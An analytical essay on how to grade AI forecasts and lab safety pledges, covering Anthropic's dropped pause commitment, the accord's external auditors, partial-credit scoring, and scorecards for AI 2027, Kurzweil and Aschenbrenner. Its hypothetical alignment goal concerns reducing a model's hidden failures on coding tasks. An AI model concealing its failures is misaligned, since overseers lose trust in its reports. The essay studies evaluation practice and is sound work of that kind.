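Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It has kept its existing protections, and since April the policy has stated that the company may also pause in other circumstances. But protection against theft by hostile states, which the old policy would have required at higher capability levels, is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

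Anthropic gives three connected reasons. First, its evaluations often leave a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Even a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, weak evidence makes it harder to persuade governments, which had in any case turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND considers the highest of its security levels "currently not possible".

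The company says it could have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first somewhat negative about the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that without the pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, without waiting for competitors. They count the Risk Reports in the policy's favour, because these explain why the company decided to proceed and cover some models it uses only internally.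 On balance, they prefer an honest admission to a commitment the company would not have kept.

Critics object that Anthropic let people believe it had firmly promised to pause. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. For this reason, Williams and Freund treat the pause as having always been conditional, though they note that others consider the original commitment stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Either reading reflects badly on Anthropic, which either failed to correct a widespread misunderstanding for more than two years or withdrew a firm commitment as it approached the thresholds.

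Even so, announcing the change openly was better than quietly using the exemption. The drawback is that anyone could have noticed if Anthropic broke the old promise, but Anthropic itself writes the reports that partly replace it.

OpenAI made a similar change when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Both companies made some of their safety duties depend on their competitors, OpenAI by adding an exception and Anthropic by moving the duties into a list of recommendations.

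### Opposite temptations

When the evidence is unclear, a company is tempted to declare that it has met a Roadmap goal but has not yet crossed a capability threshold. Meeting the goal earns it praise, while crossing the threshold brings extra work, delay or bad publicity. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued against its own old policy on the grounds that it gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached the higher levels.

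OpenAI's research intern and Anthropic's old entry-level threshold describe similar capabilities, but OpenAI wanted to announce an intern, while Anthropic would have had to make a safety case if a model reached its threshold. OpenAI's definition required only that the system carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, whereas Anthropic's required a model to automate an entry-level researcher's job fully. Under the published definitions, OpenAI could honestly count a system that completed 60% of a junior researcher's tasks as a success, and Anthropic could honestly judge the same system to be safely below its threshold.

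Companies sometimes act against these incentives. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether its models had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

A written rule would be more dependable than restraint. When the evidence is doubtful, the rule should go against the owner's interest by treating a goal as unmet and a threshold as crossed. Anthropic adopted something close to this in October 2024, when it began requiring itself to show that its models were far enough from each threshold. Unfortunately, it also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new risks or be too cautious. It could have kept the fixed tests, added others as needed and published its reasons whenever it overruled the result of a fixed test.

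A rule that ties a consequence to a threshold will fail if the company is unwilling to accept the consequence, because it can rewrite the threshold before crossing it. Removing the pause may therefore make Anthropic more candid about its models' capabilities, but it also weakens the company's obligation to act on them.

### What the promised auditors could check

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each agreed to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditor will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in *US President Donald Trump,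 Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

That wording covers some of the questions that Anthropic's archive leaves open, but not all of them.

| Question | Could the auditor answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the company's monitoring work as designed? | Yes, this is the auditor's stated task |
| Is the design good enough? | Only if the company includes this in the audit |
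| Did the automated red-teaming match all the bounty participants together? | Possibly, with access to the full findings |
| Has a model crossed a capability threshold? | Not necessarily, since the auditor could check the monitoring without judging the threshold |
| Did the company change a goal after learning the result? | Only with access to dated internal records |

The timetable gives companies a good deal of control over what "as intended" means. They are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They can therefore choose the auditor before they finish writing the standards. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

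Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could accept a narrow assignment and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

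Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. An annual outside review checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's procedures, not what the outcomes were. Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report only if the Trust requests one, or if the report is both significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold.

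By rewording that threshold in July, Anthropic also changed when it must submit to outside review. An auditor with access to internal records could check what staff believed about their most capable model at the time of each rewording.

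## Scoring partial fulfilment

If the only grades are pass and fail, a company that keeps one of its two promises gets the same grade as a company that keeps neither. Likewise, a forecaster who predicted a benchmark score of 85% gets a miss whether the best model scored 84% or 20%. Pass/fail grades leave out the size and direction of the error, which readers need to judge the next forecast.

The usual remedy is to add a third grade, "partial", for outcomes that meet some of the stated conditions and fail others. This keeps some of the information that a two-grade scale loses, but it also lets graders avoid calling a failure a failure. Few people would grade a clear failure as a success, but a partial is easier to defend because nearly every failure has some part that went right. Wording like Anthropic's "broadly achieved" could justify either a success or a partial.

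### One record, three scores

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its writers grade them in the following edition. They have graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. The overall score depends on how much a partial is worth:

| Forecasts made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count for nothing | Half credit | Full credit |
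|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The writers publish two of the three scores, the strict hit rate and the half-credit score. The full-credit score can be calculated from their counts. By the strict rate, 2025 was easily their worst year. With half credit, 2018 was slightly worse, and with full credit, 2025 was better than the average of the earlier years.

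Full credit for partial fulfilment is too generous, because many of these forecasts join two conditions. Suppose a forecaster always predicts two independent things, each with a 50% chance of happening. Both will happen 25% of the time, and exactly one will happen 50% of the time. The strict hit rate will be 25%, but with full credit for partial fulfilment the forecaster will score 75% while doing no better than tossing coins. Calling a trial successful if it succeeds on any one of its outcomes is the same mistake.

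All five partials from 2025 had more than one part. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for each grade:

| Forecast | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Three groups reported discoveries | Broad agreement that the discoveries were significant |
| A deepfake or AI-driven cyberattack triggers the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security | AI risks reached the UN Security Council | An emergency debate triggered by an attack |
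| A film made largely with AI wins major praise and sparks a backlash | A short film won a public vote, and a cinema chain then declined to show it | Broad audience acclaim |
| Opposition to data centres sweeps the US and sways elections in 2026 | It became a campaign issue, and critics won primaries | The results of November's elections |
| Trump issues an order banning state AI laws, and the Supreme Court strikes it down | An order put pressure on states through lawsuits and funding | The Supreme Court ruling |

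These five forecasts all received half credit, but some were closer to being right than others. The film forecast was almost fully right. The forecast about NATO and the UN was that an attack would cause a debate, and no such debate took place, so a stricter grader would have called it a miss.

### Where leniency enters

The State of AI Report defines a partial as a prediction that was right about the direction but failed a specific condition. The event was the wrong size, the trend came through a different actor, or a number approached a threshold without crossing it. The report acknowledges that its writers grade their own predictions and that "readers should treat partials with appropriate suspicion."

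A forecast that comes true after its deadline counts as a miss. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. The 2019 edition graded this a miss, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. The rule is right because a forecaster with no deadline will eventually be right about almost anything that is likely to happen.

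The two rules conflict, however. The writers say their misses have more to do with timing than direction, so many of the misses were also "directionally right". A grader must then decide whether a forecast was partly right or merely early, and the definition doesn't settle it. In 2024 the writers graded two forecasts that had not yet come true. They called the first, about misuse of AI in the 2024 US election, a partial, explaining "Not yet, but there's still time". The election had presumably not taken place when they graded it. They called the second, about a training run costing more than $1 billion, a miss, explaining "Not quite yet — let's give it another year."

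Lenient grading can also count a partly fulfilled forecast as a hit. One 2021 forecast was that a small image-recognition model would match the best model's 90.88% accuracy with a tenth of its 2.44 billion parameters. The writers graded it a hit because a Google model "almost matched" that accuracy at 89.53%. That model had 475 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the best model, so it missed both the accuracy and size targets.

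Another hit was a forecast about a large AI company and a maker of chips for running AI models. According to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", which seems to conflict with the report's statement that its writers never edit a forecast after publication. Regrading both hits as partials would lower the strict hit rate only from 48% to 45%. Outsiders can find such cases only because the writers publish a reason for every grade.

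Some partial grades don't record partial fulfilment. The State of AI Report gave one to the 2018 forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate without major alternatives, commenting "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." The forecast was badly worded, and voiding it would have been more accurate. The data-centre forecast should have stayed pending until the votes were counted. Instead it is graded partial on the scorecard and listed in the report's *The Calls We Got Right*, which does at least disclose the grade.

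### How political scientists grade election pledges

Since the 1960s, political scientists have been checking whether parties keep their promises, and they have had to agree on what counts as partly keeping one. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, examined 18,743 pledges from 12 countries. They defined a pledge as a commitment to one specific action or outcome, worded so that researchers can clearly determine whether it happened. "We support fair treatment for all" doesn't qualify, because no evidence could show that a government had broken it.

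The researchers then checked laws, decrees, budgets and other sources, and in most countries graded each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. By their reasoning, a government that promised to cut a tax from 20% to 15% but cut it only to 17.5% would at least partially fulfil the pledge.

To test the grading, seven researchers independently judged the same 40 pledges. On average, any two of them agreed 93% of the time. But they all worked from the same evidence, which a specialist on each country had gathered. Researchers who had to find their own would probably agree less often.

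They found it harder to agree on what counted as a pledge. Nine researchers read part of a Canadian party's manifesto and between them identified 99 pledges, but the average agreement between pairs was only 74%. Petry and Duval also warn in *To What Extent Do Political Parties* that judging subjectively what counts as a pledge can make the data unreliable. A lab or forecaster can avoid this problem by numbering its claims when it publishes them.

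Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties fulfilled 59% of their pledges at least partially. They combined full and partial fulfilment because the data from Italy and Spain didn't distinguish them. This was a reasonable way to compare more countries, but a reader can't tell from the 59% how many pledges the parties kept in full.

Whether partly kept promises count can reverse a verdict. Université Laval's *Trudeau Polimeter* (2025) graded the 354 promises that Justin Trudeau's party made before Canada's 2021 election. The government kept 156 (44%), partly kept 113 (32%) and broke 85 (24%). Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, gives averages for Canadian governments since 1993 of 56% for promises fully kept and 70% for those at least partly kept. Trudeau's government was therefore 12 points below average on promises fully kept, but 6 points above average when partly kept promises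 are included. If a partly kept promise counts as half a kept one, the government scores 60%, against an average of 63%. It exceeds the average only if a partly kept promise counts for more than two-thirds of a kept one.

The same university does not count promises in progress as partly fulfilled. Université Laval's *Carney Polimeter* (2026) assessed 440 promises a year after the 2025 election. It found 28 fulfilled, 14 partly fulfilled, 12 broken, 113 in progress and 273 pending. If the graders had counted promises in progress as partly fulfilled, the share at least partly fulfilled would have been 35% instead of 9%.

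Pledge researchers also separate promises to change something from promises to keep it as it is. In Thomson and colleagues' data, governing parties at least partially fulfilled 89% of their promises to keep things as they were, which implies a rate of about 56% for the rest. AI scorecards should make the same distinction. The State of AI Report's hits include predictions that competitors would fail to weaken Nvidia's position and that global AI governance would make limited progress. Those may have been good forecasts, but a list with more of them would score higher even if its author were no better at predicting change.

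### Measuring pace instead of hits

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the scenario's predictions for 2025. For the numerical predictions, it estimates a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

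A pace measure gives credit for success that comes late. *AI 2027* predicted that leading companies would reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI was worth that much in October. The State of AI Report would count such a forecast as a miss, while a pace measure records that the scenario was too fast.

One prediction was about SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The best score was 72% when the scenario began, and the forecasters expected 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%. The simplest way to measure the pace is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain:

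(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

AI systems made about a fifth of the predicted gain. The AI Futures Project explains what its multiplier means but not how to calculate one from a benchmark score, so its own grade may differ. A forecaster could also compare times instead of scores. In the scenario, a model reached 85% about five months after publication, but no model had done so by the end of December, nine months after publication. By this measure, progress was less than 0.56 times as fast as predicted, and the exact pace could not be calculated until a model reached 85%.

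*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, judged the prediction much more favourably, calling it "remarkably close" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in late September. Using that score raises the share of the predicted gain achieved from 19% to 77%. A commenter objected that the model had used parallel attempts, with another model choosing among the answers, and that even if such scores counted, progress had been a third slower than predicted. The original forecast should have specified how many attempts a model could make.

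The starting point matters just as much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecast from a survey of 421 people with the results at the end of the year. The last column here applies the same simple ratio to its figures:

| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
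| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

If a result at or above the forecast counts as a hit, only SWE-bench Verified is a miss. Yet the Cybench result was 20 points above its forecast, while the SWE-bench Verified result was 7 points below. People who want to prepare for AI-assisted hacking also need to know when forecasts are too low.

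The survey first gave 55% as the starting score for SWE-bench Verified, but its organisers raised this to 71.7% several weeks later to include OpenAI's o3 model. AI systems made 78% of the predicted gain if it is measured from 55%, and 56% if it is measured from 71.7%. The forecast and the result are the same in both calculations, so whoever sets the target should also record the starting score.

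#### Combining the grades

The forecasters had to average their multipliers to get an overall figure for *AI 2027*. When they averaged within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combined the categories, actual progress was 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. When they pooled the individual predictions without grouping them, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

The two averages differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Suppose those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight were at half pace. The average over predictions would be 73%. If the eight came from four other categories, the average over categories would be 60%, because compute would have a fifth of the weight instead of nearly half.

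The AI Futures Project chose the category method because it considers compute less central to the pace of AI progress. Most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of compute, which it can track more directly. The reason is sound, and the choice doesn't seem self-serving, since it made the scenario look less accurate. But the group explained the choice in a footnote to the grades, and a less scrupulous forecaster who explained the method that late could calculate both averages and then find a good reason for the higher one.

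The choice also affects the group's forecasts. In *AI 2027*, takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends 12 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before any adjustment for slower growth in compute and staff. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028.

One grade depended on which version of the prediction the forecasters used. METR measures AI coding ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error that made the predicted growth too fast. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the underlying model. The forecasters reported both figures. A grader who follows the rule for amendments should put 0.66 first, because it compares progress with the prediction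 readers saw, and give 1.04 as the corrected figure.

A revised baseline caused a different problem for the prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters now think they overestimated this speed-up in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is similar to their original estimate for the start of the year, so there was almost no progress from the original baseline but some from the corrected one. The grade mixes an error about the starting speed-up with an error about its rate of change, and a scorecard should list the two separately.

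*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90% in August 2026. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress, but the forecasters had also removed the late-2025 compute predictions and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one about SWE-bench Verified. Dropping old predictions makes sense when estimating the current pace, but they would need to grade the same predictions both times to show whether the pace had changed. They kept their worst result, for public concern about AI, but wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of it.

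Extra grades don't necessarily remove the discretion. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which an outsider runs, divides the scenario into 53 predictions and assigns each prediction one of six statuses. It counts 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The headline figure of 51% combines the first three statuses. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%, and adding the emerging ones to the headline figure gives 75%.

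### Four ways to give partial credit

Suppose the lab from the coding study sets a goal with three conditions. Its new training method must reduce hidden failures by more than 5 percentage points, leave coding ability within 2 points of where it was, and achieve the same reduction on tasks written by an outside group. The lab expects a fall of 10 points in hidden failures. It gets a fall of 8 points, which the outside group confirms, but coding ability drops by 3 points. A pass-or-fail grade would be a fail. Partial credit could take any of these forms:

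| Design | What to fix in advance | Grade for this result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conditions | Each condition as its own yes-or-no question | 2 of 3 met | Easy conditions can pad the score |
| Ordered levels | What each level requires, and which one counts as success | Level 2 of 4, on the scale below | Conditions met out of order earn nothing |
| Distance from a target | The start, the target, the date and the formula | 80% of the predicted fall | The score covers only one measure |
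| Fixed weights | How much each condition is worth | 70%, if the weights are 50, 30 and 20 | A good total can hide a serious failure |

Scoring each condition separately is probably the best default, because readers can see exactly what failed and combine the results as they like. It would have suited most of the State of AI Report's partly fulfilled forecasts. In 2019, for example, the report predicted that a quantum-computing breakthrough at Google would trigger at least five new start-ups in quantum machine learning. The breakthrough happened, but the report later found only about four start-ups. Scored as two questions, the forecast has one hit and one miss. The method works less well when a forecast says one thing will cause another, since an attack and an unrelated debate wouldn't have fulfilled the forecast about the UN.

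Scoring a result by its distance from the target works well when the target is a single number, particularly when the forecaster wants to learn how fast progress is. It would be a poor way to judge a safety requirement. A lab that aimed to stop 99% of dangerous requests and stopped 90% has achieved 91% of its target, but it lets through ten times as many dangerous requests as it intended.

Weights are useful when a goal has several aims of unequal importance, but the lab has to set them before it sees the results. If it chose weights of 70, 10 and 20 afterwards, its score would rise from 70% to 90%. The lab should also name in advance any condition that must be met for the goal to count as achieved, whatever the total score.

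### An alignment goal with ordered levels

Ordered levels work best when each level is valuable only if the earlier ones have been reached. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a simple version for AI forecasts. In each of five categories, including mathematics and video, the author named an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If AI does only the easier task, it has reached a level the author described in advance.

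The lab could write its goal in the same way: "By 30 June 2027, our training method will make the model hide fewer failures on coding tasks without making it worse at coding."

| Level | What the lab must show | What it may say |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not met | Anything less than level 1, or no published result | "We did not show that the method reduces hidden failures." |
| 1: Partly met | Hidden failures fall, and the whole 95% interval is above zero | "The method reduced hidden failures, but we did not show a fall of more than 5 points." |
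| 2: Partly met | The whole 95% interval is above 5 points | "Hidden failures fell by more than 5 points, but we did not show that coding ability held up." |
| 3: Met | Level 2, and the 90% interval for the change in coding ability is within 2 points either way | "Hidden failures fell by more than 5 points, and coding ability stayed within 2 points." |
| 4: Exceeded | Level 3, and an outside group also shows a fall of more than 5 points on its own tasks | "An outside group found the same on tasks it wrote." |

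Only levels 3 and 4 count as meeting the goal. The lab has to state this explicitly, because level 1 is easy to reach. With 4,000 trials per arm, a fall of little more than 2 points would be enough. If the evidence leaves the level in doubt, the lower one applies. If the lab reaches a higher level in August, it can report that as a late result, but the June grade stays the same. The lab can also list what evidence would change a grade, as *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does for Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions about AI.

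In the hypothetical result, the outside group's confirmation doesn't raise the grade, because the lab never reached level 3. The lab should still report the confirmation alongside the grade.

Before the experiment, the lab can also estimate its chance of reaching each level. Suppose it gives a 90% chance of reaching at least level 1, 60% for level 2, 35% for level 3 and 10% for level 4. It can then calculate a Brier score for each of the four forecasts and average them. If the method reaches level 2, the average is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.01) / 4, or about 0.08. If it reaches level 0, the average is about 0.33. A single forecast of a 35% chance of success would score 0.12 in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure.

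## Who grades, and how far self-grading raises the score

Setting levels in advance leaves less to argue about, but someone still has to decide which level a result reached, usually the person who set the goal. OpenAI declared that it had met its own goal of building a research intern, and the State of AI Report decides when its own predictions earn half credit. To measure how much self-grading raises a score, we need predictions that both the author and outsiders have graded in full.

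The clearest case is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009.

### One book, four scores

In early 2010 a blogger listed seven of the book's predictions that looked wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions and that 102 were right. The 102 included 13 he called "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided the book into 147 predictions and graded 127 as right (12 of them "essentially"), 17 as partially correct and three as wrong.

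In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions into 172 statements and had outside volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Eighteen people signed up from Less Wrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and from a futurology forum on Reddit, and nine of them graded statements. Each received the list in a different random order, so nobody could pick out the easy or embarrassing ones. The nine volunteers gave 531 grades in total, with one grading all 172 statements and another only ten. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, contributed 204 grades but could choose which statements to grade.

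| Who graded | Number of predictions | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% |

The volunteers' figures are the shares of all their grades that were "true" or "weakly true". Giving the nine volunteers equal weight, however many grades each gave, made very little difference.

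The instructions, which Armstrong published in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), were generous in some ways and strict in others. Volunteers allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, which should have covered most of what he called "essentially correct". They also did not mark him down for stating the obvious. But they gave no benefit of the doubt to ambiguous statements, and they accepted a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

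In his report, Kurzweil graded 78% of his 147 predictions as entirely correct by the end of 2009. AI for Good, a United Nations programme, later quoted him as saying that 86% "were correct to the year".

### How much of the gap the objections explain

Commenters on Armstrong's results suggested several ways in which the volunteers' grading might have been unfair. One was that Armstrong had split the text into more statements than Kurzweil had, which lowers the score if, say, one false claim becomes three false statements. But even if all 25 extra statements were wrong, the 127 that Kurzweil counted as correct would be 74% of the 172, so splitting explains at most about 12 of the 44 points between his score and the volunteers'. Splitting can also raise the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional.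 Splitting that prediction in two gives one miss and one very easy hit.

Strangers are also less likely than the author to read a vague sentence charitably. The volunteers graded 11% of statements as impossible to decide and 14% as weakly false. Counting all of those as correct would raise Kurzweil's score from 42% to about two-thirds. Making both concessions in full would nearly close the gap, but it would also settle every doubt in his favour. A moderate allowance is to leave out the undecided grades and assume that half of the extra 25 statements were right. He would then score 81% by his own grading and 48% by the volunteers' (228 of the 473 remaining grades), still a gap of 33 points.

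The volunteers may also have got some facts wrong. One reader who regraded some of the predictions said they had nearly marked one false because they didn't know the technology existed. But for such errors to explain the remaining 33-point gap, the volunteers would have to have been wrong about nearly two-thirds of the statements they judged false or weakly false. It would have been worth testing this, as one commenter proposed, by showing graders Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many changed their minds.

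Kurzweil's explanations suggest that he and his critics disagreed more about what words meant than about facts. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He graded this correct, and his evidence included a jacket with many hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He graded this "essentially correct" after counting the printer on a person's desk and expecting each core of a processor to count separately. He maintained that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used", while IEEE Spectrum cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 6% of non-memory chips by 2015.

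Experts gave another famous set of forecasts a score about as low as Kurzweil's. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes a panel of eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds who graded 100 predictions from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener and judged about 45% of them accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the predictions, which Muehlhauser takes as a sign of great overconfidence. The similar score proves little about Kurzweil because the predictions were different, but it makes his low score harder to blame on amateur graders.

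A grader from the same profession may be no stricter than the forecaster. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist calls Kurzweil's grades "essentially sound" and reports a similar record for his own forecasts, with 66% correct and 22% "essentially correct".

Most of the gap is probably real, but it doesn't measure self-serving bias alone, because Kurzweil and the volunteers followed different rules. A clean test would have the author and outsiders grade the same list under the same instructions. The case does show that when a word like "common" has no threshold, an author can sincerely report a score twice as high as strangers would give.

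### Graders who disagree with each other

A 2020 follow-up covered the same book's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements, much more harshly this time, with about 24% of grades true or weakly true and half flatly false. Kurzweil's 2010 report came too early to cover these predictions, so the follow-up is mainly useful for showing how far graders agree.

The volunteer graders agreed moderately. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of the grades for a statement averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and about 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly. Five statements, including one that phone calls would routinely carry three-dimensional images, were rejected outright by every volunteer who graded them. The volunteers disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue". Agreement also varied among the 1967 forecasts.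 The panel agreed about satellite broadcasts to home receivers and disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

When graders disagree, the total also depends on whether someone counts individual grades or averages them for each statement, and neither method is wrong. In the 2019 exercise, 12% of the individual grades were "true", but only 3 of the 105 statements had an average that rounded to "true". If eight out of ten graders call a statement true and two call it false, for example, the average is "weakly true".

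In 2022 another assessor graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and put his accuracy at 7%. This assessor argued that anything short of "true" is a miss if we read the prediction as written. By that standard, the nine volunteers' score for 2009 would fall from 42% to 27%. The volunteers graded a different list, so their score isn't directly comparable with the 7%, but strictness probably accounts for some of the difference.

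### Three evaluations of one essay

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. An audit in June 2025 compared its numerical forecasts with public data. Harris assessed the whole essay in March 2026 (*How did Leopold do?*), and Edison graded eight of its main predictions that June (*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*).

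| Prediction | June 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in AI investment | On forecast | Ahead | On track, exceeded |
| More efficient algorithms | Roughly on forecast | Ahead | On track, together with computing power |
| AI revenue | Several months behind | Behind | Behind, but not graded |
| Open-source AI fades | Not assessed | Missed | Wrong |
| AI does an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Plausible | Unresolved | Open |

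The evaluations agree on the inputs, where the essay gave numbers, but they are not independent. Edison drew on both earlier evaluations, and Edison and Harris both relied heavily on the AI model Claude.

The score also depends on which predictions the grader includes. Edison's tally is three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It leaves out the essay's predictions about revenue and a shocking leap in capability, because Edison did not want to count them as successes. This avoided giving Aschenbrenner undeserved credit, but it also excluded two predictions that might have counted as misses.

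Aschenbrenner wrote that by 2025/26 AI systems would "outpace many college graduates". "Outpace" is as open to interpretation as Kurzweil's "common", so a grader has to choose a meaning before looking at any evidence. *Retrospective Book Review*, by a group who read the essay together, judges the prediction "absolutely" true of homework and exams. Edison restates it as outpacing graduates "across knowledge work" and grades it on track, citing benchmark scores. Someone who took it to mean replacing a graduate in an office would want evidence of AI doing jobs without help.

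Edison handled the open-source prediction more carefully. The narrow reading was that the best models would stay proprietary, which was still true. The broad reading was that open models would fall far behind and the United States would keep a lasting advantage. Edison graded the broad reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it, and marked it wrong because open models were only three to six months behind. A commenter replied that the prediction was wrong, but not clearly wrong. Edison conceded that "open source fades" and "no lasting advantage" were separate claims, and that a reader could think the first wrong and the second unsettled. The two claims should have had separate grades.

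#### Saying what would change the verdict

Edison also lists the evidence that would reverse each main verdict. The open-source grade returns to "open" if the gap between open and proprietary models exceeds about 18 months for two generations in a row. The grade on college graduates becomes "wrong" if, by the end of 2026, the best models still cannot complete most representative entry-level tasks without a person correcting the work afterwards.

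With such conditions, critics know what evidence to bring, and the grader would be embarrassed to ignore it. The conditions can also expose a weakness in the grade. Edison used benchmark scores to call the prediction about graduates on track but would reverse that grade based on finished work, which is a different standard. Because Edison wrote the conditions after seeing two years of results, they constrain only future changes to the grades. The most important condition is also unfinished. Edison will mark the 2027 prediction wrong if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by 1 January 2028, and has promised to define that phrase before the deadline.

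### AI models as graders

Harris wrote the prompts and decided on the presentation, but Claude did the analysis. Google's Gemini then criticised the analysis in two rounds. Edison directed and reviewed a scorecard, and Claude helped gather the evidence for each verdict. An AI can grade a long essay cheaply and do it again every month, which few volunteers would do.

These cases show how people used AI graders in 2026, but not how accurate the graders were. Readers prompted two corrections to Harris's evaluation after Gemini's criticism. One reader pointed out that the evaluation said too little about competition between the United States and China, which is central to the essay, and Harris added a section. Harris also softened the wording that called revenue the "clearest miss" after another reader objected that the best figure was $60 billion against a predicted $100 billion, with the deadline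 still months away.

AI judges do better on narrower tasks. The two judge models in Gringras's study nearly always agreed, but they were judging short answers. The grader of an old forecast has to decide what the forecast meant, find the evidence and choose which sources to trust. Two models may also agree because they were trained on the same articles. Claude has a conflict of interest, because Edison's evidence includes a Claude model's benchmark score and Anthropic's revenue. This conflict may not have affected any grade, but few readers would accept an Anthropic employee as the only grader of those lines.

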